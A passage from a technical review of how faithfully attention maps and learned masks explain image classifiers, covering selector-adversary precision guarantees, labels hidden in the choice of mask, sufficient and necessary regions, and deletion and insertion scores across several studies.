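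where $B$ is the imbalance between the classes and $\alpha$ measures how successful Morgana is compared with Merlin. The remaining quantity, $\kappa$, describes a way in which the data can hide a code. Suppose one class consists of six pictures with a single fish and one picture with six fruits, and the other of six pictures with a single fruit and one with all six fish. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Morgana can exploit this in only two of the fourteen pictures. Yet each individual fish appears once in each class, so the precision is only 50%. Here $\kappa$ is 6.

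With both error rates at 5% and the other quantities equal to 1, the formula guarantees a precision of 90%. If $\kappa$ is 10 instead, the guarantee falls to about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody can yet calculate $\kappa$ for a realistic set of images, but Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that selectors would struggle to find and exploit a large value.

The guarantee also depends on how well Morgana can search. With 14 columns of census data and at most seven shown, Morgana can try all 3,432 combinations of seven. There are about $10^{27}$ ways to choose 20 patches out of 196, too many to try, so another network or an optimiser has to do the search. In tests on pairs of digits, the guaranteed precision was close to the measured precision for large masks but much too low for small ones. The theory covers only two classes. The training algorithm also gives both selectors the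 correct label, so classifying a new photograph would require a further step.

In an experiment with census data, Wäldchen and colleagues trained the classifier to accept only men, allowed Merlin to show one column, and penalised it for showing the person's sex. When Morgana, the adversary, was ineffective, Merlin showed the education column for men and the working hours for women, so the choice of column revealed the person's sex and the classifier could still discriminate. When they required the classifier to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to showing sex. A heavier penalty stopped that, but accuracy fell to 45%.

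### Demonstrated and possible cases

For images, the clearest demonstrations are L2X's single pixels, the masks that encoded digits by hiding or showing rectangles, and REAL-X's choices among four patches. The chest X-rays come closest to a practical case. Convolutional networks appear to have encoded a diagnosis in their choice of region there, although nobody had arranged the data to make this easy. The extent is uncertain because the evaluator is weak on sparse masks. In most of these cases the predictor learned from the selector's masks, and in all of them a penalty or a fixed limit kept the visible region small.

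The same pressure grows as the permitted area shrinks, so it is weaker in networks that keep a quarter of the photograph or more. If the whole bird fits inside the mask, the predictor can learn to identify the species from the bird, and a code would add little.

Some designs make a learned code unlikely. Dallain and colleagues choose windows with a network that was never given labels, and they trained their classifier on whole photographs. Baumhauer and colleagues' selector works about as well with a classifier that was already trained and kept fixed, which can't have learned a code. Saccader ignores the positions of its patches, which rules out the wall trick but not the sea-and-grass trick.

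iFAM and the masks of Alshami and colleagues are more exposed, because selector and classifier learn together. Both cope better with unfamiliar backgrounds than ordinary networks do. That suggests that the information comes from the bird, but not whether the classifier gets it from the bird's pixels or from the shape of the mask. The classifier of Formby and colleagues also learns from unmasked pictures, which leaves less room for a code without excluding one.

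Under Puli and colleagues' definition, a mask that follows a bird's outline need not encode anything, even if the outline identifies the species, because the pixels it keeps already show that outline. A mask that keeps the sea and removes an albatross-shaped region does encode the species, because the sea pixels alone would not reveal the bird's shape.

EVAL-X could test the exposed designs if its random masks resembled the model's own in size and smoothness. One way to do this is to train the evaluator with each photograph masked by the model's mask for another photograph, chosen at random. The masks would then have realistic shapes but no connection to the class of the photograph they are applied to. If the evaluator did much worse than the model's own classifier on the original pairs of photograph and mask, the classifier would probably be using the shape or position of the masks to predict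 the class.

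## Sufficient, necessary and unused regions

If a mask keeps only an albatross and satisfies the first three premises exactly, the sea can't have affected the label, but the classifier may still have ignored most of the bird. To test the premise of use, an experimenter has to hide parts of the kept region and check whether the prediction changes.

### One map, three networks

Let $f(x)$ be the label a network gives to picture $x$. Let $x_S$ be the picture with only region $S$ visible and a fixed fill, such as black, everywhere else, and let $x_{\setminus S}$ be the picture with only $S$ hidden. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give definitions that amount to

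$$S \text{ is sufficient if } f(x_S)=f(x), \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } f(x_{\setminus S})\neq f(x)$$

The whole image is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone explains little. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) therefore also requires a sufficient region to be minimal, meaning that no smaller region inside it is sufficient. Kelly and Chockler call a region complete if it is sufficient and necessary and contains no smaller region that is both.

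Three hypothetical networks detect eyes using different rules, and a mask keeps only the two eyes of a face. The table shows whether each eye is sufficient, necessary or unused under each rule.

| The network outputs "face" if it receives | Left eye | Right eye | Both eyes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one eye | sufficient, not necessary | sufficient, not necessary | sufficient and necessary |
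| both eyes | necessary, not sufficient | necessary, not sufficient | sufficient and necessary |
| the left eye | sufficient and necessary | neither | sufficient and necessary |

In all three cases, the map is identical and the kept region as a whole passes both tests. Only testing each eye separately shows that the left-eye network never uses the right eye.

Hiding one eye at a time isn't enough either. In the network that accepts either eye, hiding the right eye changes nothing, just as in the left-eye network, unless the left eye is hidden too. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) has a similar example, in which two arsonists drop matches in a forest so dry that one match would burn it down. Neither match is necessary, but the forest would survive if neither were dropped, so under the paper's definition the two matches together are a cause of the fire.

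An exact hard mask makes the kept region sufficient by design, because the classifier computed the label from that region alone, but it doesn't make the region minimal or necessary. To test for necessity, an experimenter must choose whether to rerun the selector or hold the mask fixed. Suppose the selector picks the left eye and the experimenter paints over it. Rerunning the selector tests whether the model could have produced the same label without the left eye, since the selector may switch to the right eye. Holding the mask fixed tests what the original prediction depended on, since the classifier then receives no eye and the label may change. Elsayed and colleagues did neither when they blacked out Saccader's patches, because they measured the effect on a separate ResNet-50.

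Hiding a region can show that it is necessary for a prediction, but not why. In one of Kelly and Chockler's photographs, hiding the area around a colobus monkey's muzzle changed the label from "colobus" to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The muzzle was necessary for "colobus" but not for recognising a monkey, and the test doesn't show whether its colour or its shape mattered.

### The limits of a small sufficient region

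A region that is sufficient for a label can stop being sufficient when more of the image is visible. Kelly and Chockler found an example with ResNet-50. The model classified a small part of a photograph as "ladybug", but with 10 or 20 more pixels of the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers), it changed the label to "eft", a young newt. It classified the complete photograph as "ladybug" again.

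A map of sufficient pixels and a map of necessary pixels for the same prediction may not overlap at all, because a real classifier may change its label when more pixels are revealed. If it never did, every sufficient region would share at least one pixel with every necessary region, since hiding a region that didn't overlap the sufficient one would leave the label unchanged.

For an ordinary classifier, a tiny sufficient region also preserves the label but usually not the confidence. ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60. Given only the sufficient region, its confidence in that label was 0.04, still the highest of the 1,000 classes. A region that was both sufficient and necessary raised the confidence to 0.76, and a region that matched the original 0.60 covered 82% of the picture. On average over three networks and three datasets, Kelly and Chockler's search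 found sufficient regions covering about 4% of the picture, while complete regions, which keep the original confidence, covered about 53%.

### Attended regions with no effect on steering

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) tested whether a network that steers a car from front-camera video uses the regions it attends to. Five convolutional layers turn each 80-by-160-pixel frame into a 10-by-20 grid of feature vectors. A recurrent network gives each vector a softmax weight, joins the weighted vectors end to end, and predicts from the result how sharply the car should turn. Joining the vectors instead of adding them preserves their positions and made the predictions more accurate.

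Attention did not reduce accuracy. On about seven hours of driving released by Comma.ai, the network with attention had an average steering error of 2.44 to 2.56 degrees, depending on one training setting, compared with 2.54 for a similar network without attention.

Kim and Canny expected the maps to include irrelevant places. The network has to pass on anything that might matter before its later layers can determine what it is, so it attends to bushes in areas where road signs often stand. They filtered the maps in four steps:

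1. Enlarge the attention map to the size of the frame and smooth it.
2. Scatter 500 random points over it, more densely where attention is high, and group them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins closely packed points and discards isolated ones.
3. Draw an outline around each cluster, set every pixel inside it to zero, and measure how much worse the steering prediction gets.
4. Delete the clusters that made no difference from the map.

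On the Comma.ai data, 62% of the clusters that the attention maps highlighted had no effect on the network's predictions. On about an hour of highway driving from a second source, the figure was 58%.

However, some of those clusters may have been redundant rather than unused. Kim and Canny hid one cluster at a time. If the left and right lane markings each show the direction of the road, hiding either may change nothing, and the filter would delete both. They also measured the loss of accuracy rather than the change in steering, so a cluster appears to have no effect if hiding it moves the prediction from one degree too far left to one degree too far right. Conversely, an irrelevant cluster may appear to matter, because the black shape that hides it could disturb the steering.

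It is also unclear what Kim and Canny hid, because their introduction describes setting a cluster's attention weights to zero, while their method section describes blacking out pixels. Setting the weights to zero is a form of late masking, so traces of the cluster can survive in neighbouring vectors. Blacking out the pixels avoids that but can change the attention map.

The network did not necessarily make a mistake by attending to a bush that had no effect on the steering, since a road sign in the same place might have mattered. The raw map shows the places the network passed on for further processing, and the filtered map keeps only those that changed the result.

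### Several sufficient regions in one picture

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) started from the prediction and searched for all the small regions that could have produced it. They studied VGG on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. They counted a region as sufficient if VGG was at least 90% as confident in the label from that region alone as from the whole photograph, and as minimal if no smaller region inside it reached that level.

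With 49 patches there are about 563 trillion possible regions, too many to try them all. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes such searches as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Shitole and colleagues used a beam search, which follows a limited number of candidates. In its widest version, the search starts with the 15 patches that a heatmap ranks highest. It adds each of 15 further patches to each candidate in turn, keeps the best 15 of the 225 results, and repeats until the regions reach the threshold.

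Ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture, were enough for 80% of the photographs. Ranking the patches by Grad-CAM gave a sufficient region that small for only about half of the photographs.

Shitole and colleagues conclude that a photograph has about two sufficient regions if the regions share no patches, or about five if two regions may share one patch. But their figures conflict. One table shows an average of 1.87 regions without overlap, with two as the most common number, while another shows exactly one region for 79% of photographs.

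A later comparison supports the lower count. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) ran the same search and their own method on ResNet-50. Their method moves a circular window over the photograph instead of using a fixed grid. The table gives the share of 3,923 ImageNet photographs by the number of non-overlapping regions found.

| Regions found | Shitole and colleagues' search, 90% of confidence | Chockler and colleagues' search, 90% of confidence | Chockler and colleagues' search, same label only |
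|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 52% | 8% |
| Two | 19% | 31% | 18% |
| Three | 6% | 12% | 27% |
| Four or more | 5% | 4% | 47% |

The number of sufficient regions in a photograph depends heavily on how "sufficient" is defined. About half of the photographs have more than one region that preserves 90% of the network's confidence, and more than nine in ten have several that preserve the predicted label.

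The additional regions can reveal errors that would not be visible in a single map. In a photograph of a tennis player, Chockler and colleagues found three regions that were each enough for ResNet-50 to predict "racket". Two contained parts of the racket. The third contained only a piece of the player's shorts, yet the network's confidence was slightly higher for it (0.25) than for the two racket regions (0.23).

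Networks also differ in how their confidence depends on the patches within a region. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, removed patches from sufficient regions one by one and counted the smaller regions that preserved at least half of the original confidence. ResNet-50 had about 300 per photograph, ConvNeXt-T about 5,400 and Swin-T, a transformer, about 7,300. Removing a patch is therefore more likely to sharply reduce ResNet-50's confidence, while the confidence of the other two networks tends to decline gradually. Two networks can therefore highlight the same area even if a few patches were decisive in one and many contributed a little in the other.

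Shitole and colleagues present their results as a structured attention graph. It starts from up to three sufficient regions and branches into smaller ones, each with one patch fewer and labelled with its confidence. In one graph, VGG misclassified a fence on a beach as a shopping cart. Its confidence in "shopping cart" was 52% with the fence alone and more than 83% with the fence and its reflection, so the reflection added evidence although it wasn't enough by itself.

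Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 students in three groups. Each student saw ten photographs, each with two partly hidden versions, and had to choose the version for which the network would be more confident in its original label. Students with graphs got 8.6 out of 10 right on average. Those with heatmaps from Grad-CAM or another method, I-GOS, scored 5.3 and 5.4, little better than guessing. The graphs had an advantage because they list confidences for partly hidden pictures, and the interface highlighted the relevant ones when a student clicked on an answer. In another test, with 40 students, scores fell when the researchers removed either the highlighting or the branches. The study shows that heatmaps are a poor guide to how the network's confidence changes when part of a picture is hidden, but it does not show that the students understood why the network was more confident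 in one version.

For an ordinary classifier, a map of one sufficient region is incomplete because the classifier also received the other regions, which may have contributed to the label. A classifier behind an exact hard mask received only the selected region, so its map includes all the evidence it used for this prediction. But the map doesn't show which other regions would also have been sufficient, such as the shorts when the mask selects the racket.

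### Sufficient pixels that people can't recognise

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for sufficient regions by starting with the complete image and repeatedly hiding the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, convolutional networks needed on average less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50, to be 99% confident. These pixels were often scattered across the image.

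When Carter and colleagues kept only 5% of the pixels in each test picture, a ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of the pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for complete pictures. Four people shown such pixels were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the picture to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels were often near the border. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network's strong evidence for a class comes from pixels that mean nothing to a person.

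Such a region may explain little to a person, who can't learn from 50 coloured dots why the picture shows a bird. Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies on meaningless patterns, a faithful method should show them. A method that favours sensible-looking regions would make the model seem better than it is. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which were in the photographs because dermatologists already suspected cancer. A faithful map would mark the ruler and reveal the fault.

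That reply is convincing if the model does rely on those pixels, but their being sufficient doesn't show that it does. A network that is confident about 50 pixels may use different evidence when given the whole picture. The network never encountered such sparse pictures in training, and there are so many ways to choose 50 pixels out of 1,024 that the search could find combinations that happen to trigger that one network. A test with two ResNet-18s, trained in the same way from different random starts, supports this suspicion. When the pixels were chosen with the first, the second classified only 25.8% of the pictures correctly.

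Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels nevertheless carry information about the class, because new networks trained only on the chosen 5% reached 95.0% accuracy. But the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so the choice itself may encode the label and account for part of this accuracy. New networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels, whose selection can't encode the label, reached 51.3%. Scattered pixels therefore do carry information, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between 51.3% and 95.0% comes from the content of the chosen pixels.

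An exact hard mask removes the doubt about the complete picture, because the model can classify only from the pixels it keeps. If it keeps 50 scattered pixels, a map showing them is correct. How much the map helps a person depends on the fault it reveals. If it highlights the sky behind a traffic light, a possible remedy is to train on pictures with other backgrounds, but scattered dots show only that something is wrong.

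The size of the sufficient region does not reliably indicate whether an image has been misclassified. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sufficient regions than correctly classified ones, but Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, report that misclassified images have larger ones.

Hiding a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing made the sufficient regions larger. A ResNet-18 trained and tested this way was one percentage point less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but five points more accurate on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones, which suggests it relied less on fragile patterns. Designers of built-in masks can also require whole patches or smooth outlines, which rules out maps of scattered dots. But a classifier that receives a whole patch may still use only a few pixels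 inside it, and the map would not show this.

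## Measuring the faithfulness of an attention map

A researcher can learn a lot about a single prediction by hiding regions one at a time, but this is too slow for comparing many maps over thousands of photographs. Most studies therefore summarize a map's faithfulness as a score. The common scores measure different things, and the map that ranks best on one often does not rank best on another.

### Deletion and insertion

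Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed the two most widely used tests in 2018. Both treat the map as a ranking of image regions. Deletion works as follows:

1. Give the network the complete image and record the probability of the class it predicts.
2. Hide the region that the map ranks highest, for example by painting it black, and record the probability of the same class again.
3. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is hidden.
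4. Plot the probability against the hidden share of the image and calculate the area under the curve.

If the prediction depends on the top-ranked regions, deleting them first makes the predicted probability fall early, so the area under the probability curve is small. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores regions in the same order, so a large area is better.

Suppose a photograph consists of four equal quarters: an albatross's head, its body, the sea and the sky. If $p_k$ is the probability of "albatross" after step $k$ of $n$, the area is

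$$A=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

The table compares a map that ranks the head first with one that ranks the sea first.

| Test | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: head, body, sea, sky | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Deletion: sea, sky, head, body | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Insertion: head, body, sea, sky | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

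The area depends only on the order of the regions. A map with values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for head, body, sea and sky gets the same 0.31 as one with 0.9, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.1, although the second map shows the sea as nearly as important as the head. *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) therefore also calculates the correlation between each region's value on the map and the fall in probability when that region is removed. In the example, the correlation is 0.94 for the first map and 0.57 for the second.

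The area also depends on the network. Some networks lose confidence quickly whichever part of the image is missing, so any map of such a network will get a good deletion score and a poor insertion score. A study that compares maps from different networks therefore needs a control for each network, such as the area obtained by removing regions in random order.

Built-in attention maps complicate the test because the network computes a new map for every altered picture. The test ranks regions by the original map, but from the second step onwards the predictions use different maps.

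### Confidence drop, localisation and random weights

Average drop needs only one altered picture per image. It rescales the map $M$ so that its values run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by the result, and measures the relative loss of confidence:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;p(x)-p(M\odot x)\big)}{p(x)}$$

A map that keeps only the albatross's head has a drop of $(0.90-0.50)/0.90$, or 44%. A low drop suggests that the marked region is nearly sufficient. The opposite test multiplies the image by $1-M$ to hide the marked region, and a high drop then suggests that the region is nearly necessary. A third score measures how often confidence rises when only the marked region remains.

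The size of the map's bright area affects all three measures. Masking an image with a map that is bright almost everywhere barely changes the image, so the average drop is close to zero even though the map explains nothing.

Localisation scores compare the map with an outline or box that a person drew around the object. Some measure the overlap, while the "pointing game" checks only whether the map's brightest pixel falls on the object. These scores don't test which parts of the image the prediction depended on.

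The weight randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and moving back towards the input. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, and may only be showing the edges in the image. Passing the check is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because the map can depend on the learned weights and still be wrong about what mattered to the prediction.

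Built-in maps fail the first step of this check by design. The networks of Jetley and colleagues compute attention weights from the feature vectors, before the final classifier's weights are used. Replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers would make the labels meaningless but leave the attention map unchanged. A Grad-CAM map would change, because its gradients pass through the classifier. The attention map shows where the network gathered features, but not what the classifier did with them.

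### Pictures unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion and similar measures is that they give the network pictures unlike any it was trained on. Covering a bird's head with a large black square removes the head but also adds sharp edges, and the network may lose confidence because of the square. Gomez and colleagues raise this objection and add that the effect of hiding a region depends on what else is hidden. In the example, hiding the head lowers the probability by 0.40 in the complete picture, but by 0.50 when the sea and sky are already hidden.

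One reply is to hide the top-ranked regions in every training and test picture, train a new network on the results and measure its accuracy. Because the new network has learned from masked pictures, a fall in accuracy should mean that information was lost. But the map is meant to explain the original network. If that network relied on the head and ignored the body, the new one can learn to use the body, and accuracy may hardly fall even though the map was right. The shapes of the masks can also reveal the class, a problem that may also affect the networks that Carter and colleagues retrained on 5% of the pixels.

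Another response is to train the network on masked images from the start, as EVAL-X does with its evaluator. The masked test images then resemble its training data, provided the test masks are similar in size and shape to the training masks. The results apply only to networks trained this way, which may rely on different evidence from networks trained on complete images.

This objection applies less to a classifier trained behind an exact hard mask, which has only received partial images. Hiding a little more of the kept region changes that classifier's input much less than a black square changes an ordinary classifier's input.

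A precaution that needs less computation is to repeat the test with several fills, such as black, grey and blur, and check whether the maps rank in the same order each time.

### The dispute over attention weights

In language processing, researchers tested attention by changing the weights. The models classify an attention-weighted sum of word vectors, much as Jetley and colleagues' network does with image locations. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) summarise the dispute in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that the weights can't serve as explanations, because they didn't match other measures of a word's importance and different weights could produce similar outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) compared a model's learned weights with substitutes designed to imitate its decisions, and found the learned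 weights much more effective for prediction. Wen and colleagues conclude that this result weakens the case against attention but doesn't show that attention explains anything.

The existence of alternative weights follows from simple algebra, which applies equally to images. If a linear classifier scores the weighted sum, changing each weight $a_i$ by $\Delta_i$ leaves every class score the same whenever

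$$\sum_i\Delta_i=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i\Delta_i\,e_i^c=0\ \text{ for every class } c$$

where $e_i^c$ is the evidence for class $c$ at location $i$. With 196 locations and ten classes, that makes 11 equations for 196 unknowns, so there are at least 185 independent ways to change the map without changing any score. With 1,000 classes there are more equations than unknowns, and an exact alternative may not exist.

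Leakage also allows the attention map to change greatly while the score barely changes. Suppose information has spread across the image so that the evidence for "albatross" is 2.0 at the bird's location and 1.9 at the sea's. With weights of 0.95 on the bird and 0.05 on the sea, the score is 1.995. Swapping the weights reverses the map but lowers the score only to 1.905. Encoders that process a whole sentence mix information from different words in the same way.

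However, the products $a_i e_i^c$ still give the exact contributions for the weights that the network used, so an alternative map doesn't prove that the original is unfaithful. Jain and Wallace's second finding does show that the network didn't have to attend where it did to give that answer, just as finding several sufficient regions in a photograph shows that no single one of them was required.

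The comparison by Wiegreffe and Pinter is harder to apply to image models, because attention weights that encode the class can be very useful for prediction even if they mark only bare wall.

Wen and colleagues also ranked the word vectors in each text by attention and estimated how much information the vectors at each rank carried about the model's output. The results depended on the model's design. An encoder that reads the text in both directions, combined with one common type of attention, consistently gave more weight to more informative vectors. But when the weights were nearly equal, they did not rank the vectors by how informative they were. If the same holds for images, slight differences in brightness on an attention map do not reliably show which regions are more informative. The test pools many texts, so it describes an overall tendency rather than any single prediction.

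### Attention models and post-hoc methods on embryos

Gomez and colleagues compared built-in and post-hoc maps directly in 2022. Their networks classified microscope images of embryos, taken during fertility treatment, into 16 stages of development. Four networks had built-in attention, including the Attention Branch Network of Fukui and colleagues. A fifth, an ordinary convolutional network, supplied five post-hoc maps. All five used a ResNet-50 backbone and had similar accuracy, between 70.2% and 71.3%. The scores in the table are averages over 100 test images.

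| Map | Kind | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Drop with only the marked region shown (lower is better) | Drop with the marked region hidden (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR-NPA | built-in | 0.071 | 0.261 | 91% | 89% |
| B-CNN | built-in | 0.077 | 0.221 | 49% | 48% |
| InterByParts | built-in | 0.088 | 0.115 | 90% | 88% |
| Attention Branch Network | built-in | 0.146 | 0.249 | 59% | 48% |
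| Ablation-CAM | post-hoc | 0.095 | 0.329 | 11% | 33% |
| Score-CAM | post-hoc | 0.108 | 0.315 | 11% | 36% |
| RISE | post-hoc | 0.113 | 0.457 | 14% | 44% |
| Grad-CAM++ | post-hoc | 0.116 | 0.333 | 14% | 38% |
| Mean activation | post-hoc | 0.134 | 0.308 | 40% | 33% |

Which kind of map ranks higher depends on whether the score is computed by hiding the marked regions or by showing them. BR-NPA had the best average rank of the nine on scores that hide regions (1.67) but the second worst on scores that show them (8.0). Score-CAM was best on scores that show regions (2.75) and middling on scores that hide them (5.67). Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier argument that post-hoc methods should be more faithful because they take the whole computation into account, whereas attention reflects importance at a single point in it. They reply that built-in maps can do better, depending on the test.

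Every attention network in the table lost more confidence than the ordinary network did with any of its maps, both when only the marked region remained and when only that region was missing. This would happen if the marked regions were necessary but not sufficient, but also if the attention networks performed poorly on masked pictures, whatever the mask. The scores alone can't separate a better map from a more fragile network, because the five post-hoc maps all explain one network while each built-in map belongs to a different one. Testing each network with random maps would have helped separate the two.

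### Training the map to match the object

Recent studies have tested whether a network trained to produce better-placed maps also produces more faithful ones. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, used segmentation masks, which outline the object in each training picture. They call the result attention, but their maps are post-hoc Grad-CAM maps, which affect only the training. If $\alpha$ is the map's average value inside the outline and $\beta$ its average outside, the training loss is

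$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda(\beta-\alpha)$$

They trained six convolutional and transformer networks on pictures of pets, flowers and breast ultrasound scans. Overlap with the outlines rose substantially. For a ResNet-18, it went from 10.8% to 67.2% on pets and from 14.4% to 33.9% on the scans. Averaged over all networks and datasets, the deletion area was 13.6% smaller than with ordinary training and the insertion area was 6.4% larger.

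Faithfulness therefore improved, unlike in Akter and colleagues' study of brain scans, but by far less than the overlap did. The paper's headline improvement of more than 35% is relative to networks whose maps were guided by CLIP instead of human-checked outlines. Together, the two sets of results imply that the CLIP-guided networks did worse than networks with no guidance.

The scores may have improved because the maps now show more accurately which parts of the image the network uses. But the training also changes the network, which may now rely more on the object, so that a map centred on the object matches what the network uses. Either change would be welcome to someone who wants a classifier that ignores the background, but only the first would mean that the maps had become better explanations.

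### One audit, two fills

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) compares explanations for four networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. For ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, it uses attention rollout, which averages the attention weights in each layer and multiplies the results across layers. The model uses these weights to make its predictions, but it never computes the combined map. For the other three networks, the paper uses Grad-CAM. One of these, a ResNet-18 with CBAM modules, also has spatial attention, but its scores are for its Grad-CAM map, not its attention maps.

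Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test on the wafers using a blur instead of zeros. They also ran a separate test on photographs of manufactured objects, some of which were defective. The last column gives the overlap between the attention map and the true defect.

| Network and map | Wafers, zeros: deletion area | Wafers, blur: deletion area | Objects: deletion area | Objects: overlap with defect |
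|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 | 24.4% |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 | 10.2% |
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 | 13.3% |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 | 14.1% |

Rollout looked far more faithful than the other maps when pixels were replaced with zeros, but it dropped to third place when they were blurred. Zero is the value of the empty background in a wafer image, so filling with zeros removes a defect completely, whereas blurring can leave part of it visible. Jia and colleagues therefore consider zeros the better choice for wafers, but they conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a combination of model, explanation and fill, not to the map alone.

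In the zero-fill test on the wafers, hiding pixels in random order gave areas of 0.480 for ViT-Tiny, 0.498 for the ResNet and 0.508 for the DenseNet, so the Grad-CAM maps of the two convolutional networks were about as good as chance. Grad-CAM applied to ViT-Tiny scored 0.492. Rollout did better on the same network, so its advantage on this test must come from the map. But rollout, which uses the network's built-in attention weights, did much worse than RISE, a post-hoc method that covers the image with thousands of random masks and records how the prediction responds. RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks.

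On the photographs of objects, the map that overlapped most with the defects had the worst deletion score. Jia and colleagues suggest that the attention of the transformer, ViT-Tiny, spreads over the defect without ranking the pixels that the model uses. The networks had to tell defective objects from good ones, so a simpler reason may also be that a patch of filled-in pixels can itself look like a defect, which would keep the probability of "defective" high as the real defect disappears. This part of the study used a single training run, and ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate of the four networks.

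### The sharper map was the less faithful one

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, compared two post-hoc maps of the same network, which avoids the problem of comparing different networks. Their small convolutional network recognises 38 hand signs and has built-in channel and spatial attention. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond.

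| Map | Deletion area | Insertion area | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM did better than the tighter map on every score over 200 test images. Ahmed and Syfullah attribute this to the network gathering evidence from the whole hand, some of which a map of the fingers alone leaves out. The average drop exaggerates the difference because the tighter map leaves much less of the picture visible. Deletion and insertion avoid that problem by hiding or restoring equal amounts for both maps, and Grad-CAM still did better on them. A person choosing by eye might well have preferred the tighter map.

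The maps also passed a partial randomisation check. When Ahmed and Syfullah replaced the weights of the classifier and the last stage with random values, the maps became almost uniform.

They go too far in describing the maps' focus on the hand, even in front of bright lockers and a whiteboard full of writing, as direct evidence that the spatial attention module suppresses the background. A Grad-CAM map reflects the whole network, and they did not measure the attention modules' separate contribution. The convolutional layers alone might suppress the background.

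### Removing regions in order of attention

Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans (2026) tested built-in attention itself in *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs*. Their network classifies the composition of a picture, such as whether it has a single centred shape. It divides the picture into seven regions, summarises each as a vector called a slot, and uses attention between the slots to model how the regions relate. They measure a region's importance as the total attention weight on its outgoing connections.

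On about 9,600 photographs, Behrad and colleagues removed slots in three orders: most attended first, least attended first, and random. Confidence fell fastest when the most attended slots were removed first and slowest when the least attended were. Removing only the top slot lowered confidence about five times as much as removing a random one. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 73.8% with only the three most attended slots, 36.9% with only the three least attended, and 80.4% with all seven.

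This is good evidence that the attention weights track importance for this model, and the random order is a control that the embryo study lacked. Removing slots also avoids painting over pixels. However, the test measures the importance of slots, not of regions of the photograph. The slots come from a pretrained network's features, and the vector for a person may also describe the wall behind them, so the locality premise remains unverified. The classifier also receives the slots directly, along with the attention layer's output, so they can affect the prediction without passing through the attention layer.

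The result does not hold for every dataset. When Behrad and colleagues trained the network to predict composition scores for paintings, the attention became nearly uniform, so ranking the regions by weight gives little information.

### A check for each premise

Deletion on the input image mixes the four premises together. If hiding the sea lowers the albatross score, the classifier may have received the sea's features, the sea may have leaked into the features at the bird, or the selector may have chosen a different region. Separate experiments can tell these apart:

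1. Exclusion: freeze the map, replace what it leaves out with material from other photographs, and rerun only the classifier. For an early mask this means replacing pixels, and for a late mask, feature vectors. Behind an exact hard mask, the class scores must not change at all. With a soft map they will change, and the size of the change shows how much the dark regions matter.

2. Locality: keep the pixels of a marked region, replace the rest of the photograph, and check whether the features at that region change. If they do, run the classifier on both versions to see how much the change affects the class scores. For leakage between the parts of an object, measure part specificity.

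3. Neutral selection: compare the model's probabilities with those of an evaluator like EVAL-X's, which never trained on the selector's masks. Then change the background and let the selector run again. If the model has passed the checks for exclusion and locality and the label still changes, the background must be acting through the choice of region, though not necessarily as a code.

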